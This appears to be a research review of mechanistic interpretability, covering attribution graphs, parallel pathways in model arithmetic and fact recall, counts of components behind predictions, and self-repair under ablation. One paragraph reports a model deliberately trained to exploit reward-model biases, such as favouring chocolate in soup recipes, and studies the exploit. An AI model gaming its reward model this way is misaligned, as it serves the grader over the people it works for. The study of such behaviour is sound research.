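Specifying which choice is meant resolves some of the apparent conflicts. A model can pick an option at one token and its letter at another, so two papers that report different places can both be right. Specifying the choice also makes the claims easier to test. Shuffling the letters changes the correct letter but not the correct option, so researchers can see which states change with the letter and which stay with the option.

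Without a test like that, the idea becomes trivial. In the Colosseum example, one could say that head 14 decides how much support Italy gets from the subject's name. In that sense, every component would be the locus of some decision. A choice is worth locating only if researchers can vary it separately from other choices and have a reason to care about it apart from where it happens.

The claim that one place converts options into letters doesn't cover the model's answer as a whole. An observer could read or change the letter there, but changing it would make the model name an option it hadn't favoured. The claim is also specific to one task. Jacopin found five attention heads in Llama 3.2 1B that responded to the rhyme intervention on more than one prompt, and none of them was among the ten heads that responded most when he changed the subject of a factual question. He used only four rhyme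 prompts, so this is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the idea of one location for all answers.

A model doesn't have to make even a well-specified choice in a single place. The winning option can be read after the last line of the list, but patching it there has almost no effect. In the larger Qwen3 models, the end of the first line controls the rhyming sound, but the model selects the word later. The line break in Claude 3.5 Haiku is still the best candidate for a single place, because it was the only position where the intervention changed the ending. However, nobody has shown that all influence on the rhyme passes through it, and the planned word was detectable there in only about half of the poems.

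## What do attribution graphs show about parallel pathways?

Even for a single well-specified choice, influence can reach the output by one route or several. If it all ran through one chain of steps, any of those steps could be the place where the model decides. Researchers use attribution graphs to try to map these routes. Each graph covers one prompt and shows how interpretable features influence each other and the output in a simplified copy of the model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

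### How to build an attribution graph

A single unit in a feed-forward block often responds to many unrelated things, probably because the model has to represent more concepts than it has units. Ameisen and colleagues therefore use a cross-layer transcoder, which reproduces the outputs of the feed-forward blocks with a much larger set of features. The rhyming experiment on Claude also used this method. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

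Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of the feed-forward block at that layer and at every later one. If $x^l$ is the state at layer $l$, the feature activations $a^l$ and the transcoder's estimate $\hat{y}^l$ of the block's output are

$$a^l = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^l\, x^l) \qquad \hat{y}^l = \sum_{k=1}^{l} W_{dec}^{k \to l}\, a^k$$

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Training minimises the squared error of the estimates plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive.

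The replacement model uses these estimates in place of all the feed-forward blocks and keeps the original attention heads, so it is a rough copy of the original. For an 18-layer research model, the best version had the same top token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it included only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence.

To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a closer copy, the local replacement model. At every layer and token position, they add a fixed error term equal to the difference between the block's true output and its estimated output. They also freeze the attention patterns (the weights with which each position draws on the others) and the normalisation factors at their values from the original run. The copy then gives exactly the same output as the original, but it may work differently, because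 the error terms supply whatever the features miss. The match also holds only for that input, as Hanna and Ameisen point out.

The only nonlinear step left is the threshold of each feature. The total input to feature $t$ is therefore a sum over the earlier features, the embeddings and the error terms:

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is how active the source $s$ is and $w_{s \to t}$ is a fixed weight. Each term in the sum is one edge of the graph. Suppose that a "Texas" feature contributes 1.2 to a "say Austin" feature, a "say a capital" feature contributes 1.5, and the threshold is 2. The total is 2.7, so "say Austin" is active. Removing either input would bring the total below 2 and switch the feature off. Both inputs are therefore necessary, even though the edges look like shares of a total.

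A full graph can have millions of edges, so the next step is to prune it. An algorithm scores each node by its influence on the output through all paths and keeps the most influential nodes, which account for about 80% of the total influence. It then prunes the edges in a similar way. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. Researchers label the remaining features by reading texts on which they are active, and group those with similar roles by hand. For example, several features that respond to "Dallas" become one group.

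The graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, so the last step is to test it by intervening on that model. The researchers change the activations of a group of features, often to a negative multiple of their normal values, and compare the effects with the graph's predictions. They keep the attention patterns fixed in these runs too.

### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" with "95". In the graph, information about both numbers reaches the "=" token, where several pathways process it side by side. The two that differ most are:

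| Pathway | What it takes from the numbers | Intermediate step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Near 36, near 60 | A number near 36 plus a number near 60 | The sum is near 92 |
| Last digit | Ends in 6, ends in 9 | A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 | The sum ends in 5 |

A third pathway estimates the size more precisely. In the last layers, the pathways combine in features for sums ending in 95 and in the output. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but the graph does not show that method.

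Ameisen and colleagues call the features in the third column lookup-table features, and there is a mathematical reason why the network needs something like them. Suppose that a feature receives one input from each number. Its total input is $F(x, y) = p(x) + q(y) + c$, where $c$ includes the threshold, and it is active when $F$ is positive. Then

$$F(1,4) + F(2,3) = F(1,3) + F(2,4)$$

If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one term on the right must be positive too. The feature would then also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which don't add to 5. Therefore, no single feature of this kind can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. The network has to recognise narrower combinations first and then pool them, so even one digit of the answer takes more than one step.

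The interventions mostly support this account. Suppressing the features for either number's last digit suppressed the rest of the last-digit pathway and left the size pathway mostly intact. Suppressing the features for approximate size did the reverse. When "ends in 6" was suppressed, Haiku output 98 with high confidence, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the ones column. But suppressing "ends in 9" produced 91, whereas adding 6 to 6 would give a number ending in 2. Ameisen and colleagues therefore warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

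The 98 also suggests that the size pathways carry more than an estimate of about 92. The closest number to 92 that ends in 8 is 88, so something else must have favoured a number in the nineties. Ameisen and colleagues report features that promote numbers starting with 9.

The same lookup-table features are also active outside arithmetic. One example is a list of references citing volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model has to predict the year, 1995, which it can work out by adding the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the features for 6 + 9 with those for 9 + 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. Interfering with the last-digit pathway at different steps changed only the last digit in two very different texts, which is good evidence that the pathway is a real and separate part of the computation.

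### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In one two-step route in the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "say a capital" features to activate "say Austin". The "Dallas" features also have direct positive connections to the "Austin" features, bypassing "Texas". "Texas" and "say a capital" raise the score of "Austin" both directly and through "say Austin".

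Lindsey and colleagues tested the two-step route in the original model. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the "say a capital" features, and the model named a different state capital. Inhibiting the "say a capital" features made the model name something that wasn't a capital. When they inhibited the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

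Changing "Texas" changes the answer as expected, so the intermediate step passes the control test. But the swap doesn't show that all the influence of "Dallas" passes through that step. Setting the "Texas" features to a negative multiple of their value removes the support for Texas and also pushes the model away from it, while the added "California" features push it towards Sacramento. Together these changes could overcome a direct route from "Dallas" that still favoured Austin.

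The reverse experiment would test for a bottleneck by changing "Dallas" to "Oakland" in the prompt while holding the "Texas" features at their original values. If the model still answered "Austin" as confidently as before, the direct route would contribute little. If "Sacramento" became more likely, some of the city's influence on the answer would be bypassing the "Texas" features.

Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have since found both routes in Gemma 2 2B, a much weaker open model. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that the model activated "Texas" features and then "say Austin" features, and also had shortcuts from Dallas to Austin.

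### Parallel computation and parallel selection

Attribution graphs show that not every answer comes from a single chain in which each step depends only on the one before. Lindsey and colleagues report that almost every prompt they investigated had several pathways. The model might still decide in one place, because separate pathways could prepare different information and then meet at a point where the model chooses.

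In parallel computation, a model works out several things at the same time, such as the size of a sum and its last digit. It can do this without parallel selection, in which each pathway favours some answers over others and only their combined contributions determine the answer.

The table below uses invented scores to show what parallel selection could look like for 36 + 59.

| Candidate | Size pathway | Last-digit pathway | Total |
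|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 1.25 | 2.00 | 3.25 |
| 92 | 3.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 |
| 95 | 2.25 | 2.00 | 4.25 |

The size pathway alone would produce 92, and the last-digit pathway alone would leave 85 and 95 tied. The answer 95 comes out ahead only when the two pathways' contributions are added. Its lead over 85 comes entirely from the size pathway, but it leads 92 only because of the last-digit pathway, so which pathway matters more depends on which answer 95 is compared with.

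In Haiku, the features for sums ending in 95 combine both kinds of information just before the output. They help select the answer, but they aren't the only route by which either kind of information reaches it. When Ameisen and colleagues steered against these features, the model's answers spread over a band of numbers instead of becoming arbitrary. The researchers suggest that the features for "near 92" were still influencing the output. In the graph, the lookup-table features for 6 + 9 also directly increase the likelihood of answers ending in 5.

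The same pattern appears in other examples. The 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three pathways, one each for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", meet in features for "say DAG", but each also has a direct connection to the output. In the Dallas example, pathways meet at "say Austin", and similar connections bypass it. A connection in a graph doesn't show how much the answer depends on it, so a late meeting point could still be close to a bottleneck in some of these cases.

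Lindsey and colleagues prompted Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and were able to change three parts of its computation separately. Replacing the antonym features with synonym features from an English prompt made the model give a synonym in the language of the original prompt. Replacing the features for "small" with those for "hot" gave the opposite of "hot", and replacing the language features changed the language of the answer. The operation, the word and the language are therefore separate inputs to the choice, and none of them determines the answer alone. However, the interventions were unnaturally strong. The synonym features had to be about four times as active as in an ordinary synonym prompt before the answer changed.

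### Adding up facts

The idea that a model produces an answer by summing contributions is older than attribution graphs. In 2024, Chughtai and colleagues concluded that models recall facts much more robustly by adding up several mechanisms. They called this the additive motif and expected it to apply to other tasks. Their evidence came mainly from direct contributions, so it doesn't depend on transcoders.

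An attribution graph of the 18-layer model shows two parallel pathways that differ in much the same way as the subject and relation heads. The model completes the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at 65% confidence. One pathway starts at "plays" and "sport" and raises the scores of basketball, football and other sports. The other starts at the name, raises the score of "basketball" and lowers that of "football". Inhibiting the features in either pathway had a large effect on the score of "basketball" and a much smaller effect on the features in the other pathway.

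Here too, which pathway matters more depends on the alternative answer. The pathway from the name accounts for most of the model's preference for its answer over "football", while the pathway from "sport" probably matters more when the alternative is "Chicago".

The additive account sums the pathways' direct contributions to the output, which doesn't show whether the pathways met earlier. In the graphs, they often do, and a feature with a threshold can require two inputs together, as in the "say Austin" example. So the additive account describes the last step well, but it may not describe how the model produced the contributions.

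A weak pathway can also change the answer. Lindsey and colleagues studied a version of the model that had learned to exploit known biases in reward models, the models that score responses during training. One bias favoured chocolate in recipes. Asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". In the graph, features related to the biases contributed only weakly, and less than ordinary cooking features. Yet steering against the weaker pathway changed the answer to "vegetables". An intervention that flips the answer therefore doesn't show that the pathway it targeted was the main reason for that answer.

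### Arithmetic at the last token

*All for One* (2025) seems to support the view that computation is much more concentrated. It examines mental arithmetic, in which a model gives the result immediately without writing out any steps. The method prevents each token from doing any input-specific computation in the first layers, restricts the routes by which information can move between tokens in the next few layers, and forces all computation to happen at the last token in the remaining layers.

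The restricted model was still highly accurate on a wide variety of arithmetic tasks. The paper concludes that the meaningful computation happens very late and only at the last token, which receives information from the other tokens in a few middle layers. This fits the finding by Csordás and colleagues that, for a simple arithmetic problem, changing an input token's state has little effect after about the middle of the network.

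This result is compatible with parallel pathways, because many pathways can run at one token. *All for One* is about which token position does the computation, while the attribution graph is about what happens within that position. In the 36 + 59 example, the lookup-table features and the estimates of the sum are all active at the "=" token. Lindsey and colleagues describe a similar pattern in many of their graphs, where the earlier positions have important nodes only in the early layers and the final position has them throughout.

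Some of this concentration is unavoidable, because the model predicts the next token from the final position. But accuracy did not fall much even when the other positions did very little. This is informative because a model could start adding earlier, at "59", after both numbers have begun.

But the last token is a weak candidate for a single place of decision, because it passes through many layers, each with many components, and the decision could be spread across them. The experiment also shows only that a restricted route is sufficient, and the unrestricted model might use others. Recalling facts is probably less concentrated at the last token than computing sums, because the graph of the Michael Jordan prompt shows a complex set of mechanisms adding information about him at the token "Jordan", before the end of the prompt.

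### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, a selection they describe as biased by the limits of their tools. They found parallel pathways in nearly every prompt they investigated, which is good evidence that such pathways are common where the method works, but much weaker evidence about the other prompts.

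The failures could even hide the best candidates for a single place of decision. The graphs take attention patterns as given, so they show what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The answer is "(B) 1945", but the graph for "B" shows little more than features for text that follows the label "(b)". The model must have identified 1945 as correct and probably used this to direct its attention to the right option.

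If one attention head reliably picked out the correct option and copied its letter, it would be a strong candidate for the place where the model decides its answer. An attribution graph would show the copied letter but not how the head picked that option. Interventions that keep the attention patterns fixed also leave this out, because they prevent the model from attending to a different option.

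The graphs also show only active features, so if a model chooses an answer by suppressing a rival, they leave out the rival's suppressed features. Lindsey and colleagues found a case like this in Haiku, where features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features that are active by default. The researchers could include the inactive features in the graph only because they had compared prompts with known and unknown names.

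Error terms also limit what the graphs can show about parallel pathways. They influence later features but have no inputs of their own, so a route that reaches one can't be followed further back. When the 18-layer model completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone", the graph built with the cross-layer transcoder traces 61% of the influence on the output back to the words of the prompt and the rest to error terms. When Haiku refused an obfuscated request for malware, almost all the nodes at the tokens of the request were error terms, so the graph couldn't show where the refusal came from. Error terms could therefore hide a source shared by two routes that look separate, or another route parallel to one that the graph shows.

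Pruning makes the graphs look simpler than the computation. Suppose that four routes carry 20% of the influence each and forty others carry 0.5% each. A graph that keeps the top 80% would show only the first four. For one acronym prompt, changing the pruning threshold took the graph from 27 nodes to 236. The default setting left 55 nodes, which scored 0.70 for how much of the important input they explained. The number of pathways in a published diagram therefore depends partly on a threshold that Ameisen and colleagues call arbitrary.

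The diagrams simplify further, because researchers choose which groups to show and usually leave out features with obvious roles, such as "this is a maths problem". Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure whether the groups in their diagrams were sufficient to produce the answer.

### Does the original model work the same way?

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs against the 18-layer model on 20 prompts by removing each feature in turn and measuring how much the activity of later features changed. The rank correlation between the influence shown in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72. The removals covered only a few layers at a time.

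They also made the same small change in the original model and in the local replacement model, and compared how each model's state changed as a result. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The agreement got considerably worse with each further layer, especially in the size of the changes. A short connection in a graph is therefore more reliable than a long chain, though most interesting pathways are chains.

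Interventions on the original model can confirm a particular chain, but some of these confirmations are nearly guaranteed because, with attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on the next follows from the same weights that the graph uses. The researchers also usually reported the range of layers that gave the largest effect. Effects further along the chain and on the output, such as the changes from "Austin" to "Sacramento" and from 95 to 98, are therefore better evidence than a fall in the activity of the next group of features.

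A newer measurement looks more favourable. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) tested replacement models for four language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. For the smallest, the replacement's top token matched the original's 98.7% of the time. The paper concludes from this that poor transcoder quality is not why it found no circuits of a certain type in that model.

I think agreement on the output is weak evidence that two networks use the same pathways, since they can produce the same token by different routes. Agreement rates that include easy prompts also can't be compared directly with the 50% that Ameisen and colleagues found, because they had removed those prompts. In an experiment on GPT-2, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues trained a set of transcoders further to match the model's output. The KL divergence from the original fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the graphs became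 slightly less complete, as the share of influence they could trace back to the prompt fell from 0.723 to 0.705.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, likewise notes that a simplified copy is useful only if it approximates the original well. It describes two scores for attribution graphs, replacement and completeness. Both measure how much influence avoids the error terms, so a graph could score well on both and still describe a different mechanism from the original model's.

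### Could the transcoder create or merge pathways?

A cross-layer transcoder can make a chain look like a single step. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer showed a path of seven successive "Copenhagen" features. The cross-layer graph merged them into features at layer 1 that write to many later layers. It also left out a loop in which "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features strengthen each other from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues say that if the original model contains this loop, the cross-layer graph misrepresents how the model works.

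In the Dallas example, a direct connection between "Dallas" and "Austin" means only that the copy has no other feature between them. The original model could still take several steps between them, in later feed-forward blocks whose computation the transcoder has assigned to one early "Dallas" feature. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that cross-layer transcoders make long connections more prominent. The first public software for these graphs used a separate transcoder for each layer, which can't merge layers in this way. If the Gemma graph came from that version, its shortcut needs another explanation.

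Transcoders can also split one mechanism into several. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, only narrower features that were each active on some. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe a similar case with rhymes for "bent", where several features promote words with partly matching endings. It isn't clear whether the model combines these features or the transcoder has split a single representation of the rhyme.

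Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested the method on a case that other researchers had already studied by other means. GPT-2 reads "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" and has to continue with a number above 11. The transcoder produced interpretable features that helped with the task. Some promoted larger numbers only when the first year ended in a number close to 11, and others did so whatever the year was. One promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help. The resulting account of the mechanism differed somewhat from the earlier one, mainly because many of the features were so narrow. They are probably narrow because training rewards features for being rarely active.

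The boundaries between the pathways for addition could also come partly from the transcoder. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that models represent numbers along a helix and add them by something like rotation, whereas the attribution graphs show lookup tables. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues think that transcoders can "shatter" such geometric structures, because transcoder training preserves information but not shape.

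The parallelism probably doesn't depend on how the model is analyzed. In the rotation account, the model also computes the sum separately for different periods, such as 10 and 100, and combines the results at the end. Nikankin and colleagues studied individual neurons instead of transcoder features and also found a collection of simple rules about size and remainders that together produce the answer.

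More checks of this kind should now be possible. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's feed-forward neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders, which are trained dictionaries related to transcoders. They used this to trace circuits directly through the neurons. Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons clearly worse than transcoders on their measures, so the comparison is not settled. But a pathway that appears in both neuron and transcoder graphs is unlikely to be an artifact of the transcoder. By that standard, the parallel pathways for addition have better support than the shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

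## How many components does one answer depend on?

The number of pathways in an attribution graph depends partly on where researchers prune it. Researchers can count components in the original model instead of a simplified copy, but the result still depends on which total they use to calculate each component's share of the answer. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) counted the components behind the same predictions in different ways. The usual method gave between 3,000 and 200,000 components per prediction, depending on the model, while another gave dozens, or a few hundred in some of the larger models.

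In these counts, a component is a single feed-forward unit or a single attention channel. A channel is one of the numbers that make up an attention head's output (64 per head in GPT-2). Oskin's main model, which he trained from scratch using the GPT-2 Small architecture, has 46,080 components.

### Signed and absolute counts

A component can raise or lower the score of the predicted token. If the positive contributions add up to 80 and the negative ones to −70, the net score is 10. A component that contributes 5 then accounts for about 3% of the total when signs are ignored (150), but 50% of the net score.

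To see how this affects a count, suppose also that every contribution has a size of 5, so that sixteen components push the token up and fourteen push it down. The table shows how many components it takes to reach 90% of each total, next to the medians for Oskin's main model. Those medians cover 115 predictions to which the model gave a probability of at least 30%.

| 90% of what | Target in the example | Components needed in the example | Components needed in Oskin's model |
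|---|---|---|---|
| The net score | 9 | 2 | 53 |
| All positive contributions | 72 | 15 | 11,974 |
| All contributions, ignoring signs | 135 | 27 | 23,971 |

The gap is far wider in the real model because its positive and negative contributions cancel much more. Its negative contributions are typically twenty times the net score, and the median across the eighteen models that Oskin studied is seven times the net score.

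Oskin argues that the absolute count is wrong because it treats components that push against the answer as part of the explanation for it. In an experiment that supports this, he removed the top 64 components under each ranking and compared the fall in the predicted token's score with the average change in all other scores. The ratio was 5.5 for the signed ranking and 3.2 for the absolute one, so the signed ranking is better at finding components that matter specifically to the predicted token.

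The signed count also has a weakness. In the example, any two of the sixteen positive components would reach the target. Choosing two means treating the other fourteen as cancelled by the fourteen negative ones, but the sum doesn't determine which contributions cancel which. In a real model the contributions are unequal, so ranking them isn't arbitrary. Even so, the signed count measures how few large contributions would add up to the final score, rather than how many components affect it.

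It also leaves out the rival answer, because Oskin measures the predicted token's score relative to the whole vocabulary. On the Colosseum prompt, a component that raises every country equally would count as support for "Italy".

Some other choices matter less. Lowering the threshold from 90% to 80% of the net reduces the count by about a fifth, and raising it to 99% adds about a fifth. Counting whole attention heads instead of channels reduces the count from 53 to 24. Confident predictions depend on fewer components, so these figures don't apply to answers the model is unsure about.

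In a few cases, simple arithmetic gives a minimum number of components. Gao and Gao found that no attention head in Qwen3-4B directly added more than 0.2 nats to the margin between their two arbitrary labels. The margin was about 1.3 nats, so at least seven heads had to contribute.

### Thirteen to break an answer, eight to rebuild it

The answer may not depend on a component that contributes a lot to it, so Oskin also reran the model with the largest contributors removed at the position that makes the prediction. He removed one more component on each run until the model's top token changed. In his main model, this took a median of 13 components. Removing the same number at random almost never changed the prediction.

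The model typically keeps its answer after losing the top 12 of these components, but not after losing all 13. The 13 are often called necessary, but most of them may not be necessary individually. On some predictions, removing the largest contributors never changed the token. On 11% to 28% of predictions in the four models that Oskin checked, removing more components restored an answer that removing fewer had changed.

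The opposite test measures how few components can produce the answer without the rest. Oskin kept a small set of components at the final position, zeroed every other feed-forward unit and attention channel there, and let the kept components recompute their outputs from what was left. If the model no longer gave the answer, the search added back the components that supplied the kept ones' inputs. Once the model gave the answer again, the search removed every component that wasn't needed to produce it. The median final set had 8 components.

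In the control tests, eight components chosen at random reproduced the token in none of the 115 predictions, and the eight largest contributors did so in only 7%. Oskin had already excluded the 12% of the sample that needed no components because the token embedding alone gave the right answer. What a set produces also depends on the text. When he kept a set at a position in a different text, where the model would normally predict something else, the set produced the original token only 7% of the time.

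He then repeated the tests on twelve models that other people had trained. Half of them appear below, after his own.

| Model | 90% of absolute total | 90% of net | Removal changes the answer | Enough to produce it | Predictions for which the search found a set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oskin's main model | 23,971 | 53 | 13 | 8 | 115 of 150 |
| GPT-2 (124M) | 21,390 | 81 | 12 | 6 | 131 of 150 |
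| OPT (125M) | 3,291 | 31 | 6 | 16 | 141 of 150 |
| Gemma-3 (1B) | 66,695 | 208 | 22 | 2 | 134 of 150 |
| Llama-3.2 (1B) | 63,285 | 101 | 7 | 6 | 60 of 150 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 210,394 | 191 | 9 | 2 | 32 of 60 |
| Mistral (7B) | 194,783 | 330 | 34 | 2 | 47 of 60 |

Across all twelve, the sufficient sets had a median of 2 to 16 components, and the largest models were at the small end.

The last column calls for some caution. In Llama-3.2 1B, the search found a sufficient set for only 60 of 150 predictions. In Oskin's main model, the failed searches assembled 489 components on average without recovering the token. He reasonably takes this as a sign that adding components doesn't satisfy the test by itself. But it could also mean that some answers depend on far more components than the medians, and that the search drops exactly those answers. The search can also err in the other direction by missing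 a smaller set when one exists.

In Mistral, two components can produce an answer, but destroying an answer typically requires removing 34. The first test sets every other component to zero, which also deletes the support for every rival answer, so a small contribution is enough to put the answer first. The second test removes only the top contributors and leaves thousands of other components in place, many of which still favour the answer.

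The invented Colosseum example shows that the two counts can be a poor guide to the total. The embedding favours Spain by 1.0, and heads 14 and 20 each favour Italy by 0.9. If we keep only those two heads, Italy wins by 0.8. If we delete only those two, Spain wins by 0.6. These two heads are therefore enough to produce the answer, and removing them is enough to change it. But four heads support Italy, and any other pair of them would also pass both tests.

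### What stays switched on

The sufficiency test sets components to zero at only one token position. Every other position computes as usual, and any attention channel in the surviving set can read the results. On the Colosseum prompt, the whole network would still process "Colosseum", and a channel at "of" could still read the facts retrieved there. A set of two could in principle be one channel that fetches a nearly finished answer and one unit that strengthens it. Oskin states that the result shows how many components must be active at this position for this token, not how many the model needs altogether.

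The count is much larger when it includes the components that supply the inputs. Oskin started from the components that carry 90% of the net score, added the components that supply most of their inputs, and repeated this until nothing new appeared. By this count, one prediction used 1% to 3% of the model, which was 984 components in GPT-2 and 11,114 in Mistral 7B. Removing all of them changed the prediction in at least 97% of cases in every model, while removing random sets of the same size changed it in at most 7%.

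Setting almost everything at one position to zero also puts the model in a state that never occurs in ordinary use. To check whether this matters, Oskin replaced the missing outputs with those of a fixed linear map that predicts a layer's output from its input. A related search needed 18 components with this replacement and 16 with zeros, so using zeros doesn't explain why the sets are small.

### Is the opposing mass a rival answer?

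If negative contributions are twenty times as large as the net score, they could come from a second circuit that supports some other answer. A signed count would hide that circuit. Oskin tested this with pairs of text positions that share their last four tokens but lead to different confident predictions, X and Y. These pairs make it possible to check whether the model actively suppresses X at the position where it predicts Y.

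The losing token seems to lose because the components push the winner harder, not because they suppress the loser. In at least 95% of the pairs, their total push on the loser was still positive, typically three to five logits weaker than their push on the winner. Removing eight of the components that pushed hardest for the winner changed the prediction in 30% to 72% of pairs, depending on the model. Removing the eight that pushed hardest against the loser made it win in only 8% to 26%, and Oskin reports that the same removal would help any other token as much.

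He also compared the negative contributions to the losing token with those to other words the model had considered. In every model, the ratio of negative to positive contributions for the losing token was within 0.02 of the ratio for the other words. Nearly every plausible word therefore seems to receive negative contributions like these, so they don't appear to be specific to the losing token.

Oskin attributes most of it to the overhead of carrying information between layers and keeping the residual stream organised. The fixed linear map accounts for 74% of what a typical layer adds to the state when measured by length, or about 55% by squared length, the usual measure of explained variation. The map is also relevant to the answer, because when it replaced all the components at a position, the model still gave the original token on about a quarter of predictions. The evidence against a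 hidden rival to the small set is therefore stronger than the evidence that everything outside the set is overhead.

Some opposing components do affect which answer the model gives. Gao and Gao identified about two dozen heads in Qwen3-4B that push against whichever label the model saw most recently. Removing these heads nearly tripled the average margin in favour of the correct label, but it also left the model biased towards the most recent label, so the heads help correct that bias. This doesn't contradict Oskin's result, because these heads could do this specific job while tens of thousands of other negative contributions have no particular target. But counting only the components that support an answer can miss others that help determine it.

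### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

If the contributions were independent, removing a component would lower the predicted token's score by exactly the amount it had contributed. Oskin found that the score fell by only 42% to 50% of that amount. The remaining components had changed their outputs, which made up for about half of the loss.

Wang and colleagues reported this kind of self-repair in 2022, when they studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as the one about John and Mary. They found "name mover" heads that copy the right name to the output. When they removed these heads, other heads, which they called backup heads, began to supply the name. "Negative name movers", which lower the right name's score, also became weaker. Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favors networks with backup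 parts.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, tested this on a 32-layer language model with seven billion parameters, trained without dropout. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they measured every layer's direct contribution to the score of the top token. Then they replaced one layer's output at the final position with its output on other prompts, ran the rest of the model, and measured all the direct contributions again.

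One would expect a replacement to cost at least as much as the layer's direct contribution, since it might also disrupt later layers. In most layers it cost less. The model was making up for the loss in two ways:

- **More support.** When the researchers replaced the output of attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads.
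- **Less opposition.** Late feed-forward blocks normally lower the score of the leading token. When an attention layer no longer raised that score, they lowered it less.

These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost score. Replacing a middle layer that had contributed 2 logits would therefore lower the score by only about 0.6. Attention layers accounted for more of the response when an early layer was replaced, while at layer 23 nearly all of it came from the feed-forward blocks. The model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general cause. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training itself may sometimes break components and so reward robustness, but they call this a conjecture.

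In 2024, Rushing and Nanda attributed part of self-repair to the final normalisation and part to a few late feed-forward neurons that counteract an earlier head, and do so less when that head is removed. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and probably has no single explanation.

Removing a component usually shortens the state vector, so the normalisation divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. If the divisor falls from 10 to 9, each one grows by 11%. In GPT-2 this effect was strong enough that removing components that supported a token could raise its raw score, so Oskin recommends measuring the token's lead over its strongest rival instead. His own figure of 42% to 50% uses the raw score, so part of it may be due to normalisation. Because normalisation never changes which answer is ahead, this kind of repair can't stop a rival from overtaking an answer.

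### Every ablation as a dose

An ablation gives only two measurements of a later component, one with the earlier component intact and one without it. We can't tell from these whether the later component switched on in response to the damage or had been responding all along. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) varied the size of the intervention to distinguish these possibilities.

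They asked four instruction-tuned models, with seven to nine billion parameters, whether short factual statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the asserted fact. In each model, they identified one or two feed-forward neurons, which they call the core, that had an unusually large effect on the verdict. They then set the core's activation to various values $v$ and expressed each as a dose:

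$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

Here $m$ is the midpoint between the core's normal activations on the two statements, and $\Delta$ is its activation on the partner statement minus its activation on the current one. A dose of +1 leaves the core in its normal state, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the core the activation it would have on the partner statement.

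Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 4. Setting the neuron to zero, which researchers usually describe as deleting it, is a dose of −2 on the true statement. This replaces the signal for "true" with a signal for "false" that is twice as strong as normal. On the false statement, setting the neuron to zero is a dose of +2, which doubles the correct signal. If the two activations were 6 and 5 instead, zero would be a dose of −11 on the true statement. The strength of an ordinary ablation can therefore vary widely between prompts, and even its direction can change.

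Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much each of 81 later components supported the correct verdict at each dose. (Most were single neurons, and the others were channels or fixed directions in the outputs of layers.) Between doses of −1 and +1, they describe a component's support with a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The first term is the component's support when the core is neutral. The slope $\gamma$ shows how its support changes with the core's signal. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay.

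The strongest counterweight was a neuron in the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B, with an intercept of −1.79 and a slope of −1.16. It contributed 2.95 logits against the correct verdict in the intact model and 1.79 with the core neutral. Its contribution was against the verdict in both cases and was smaller when the signal was weaker, but an ablation study would record the 1.16-logit difference as repair.

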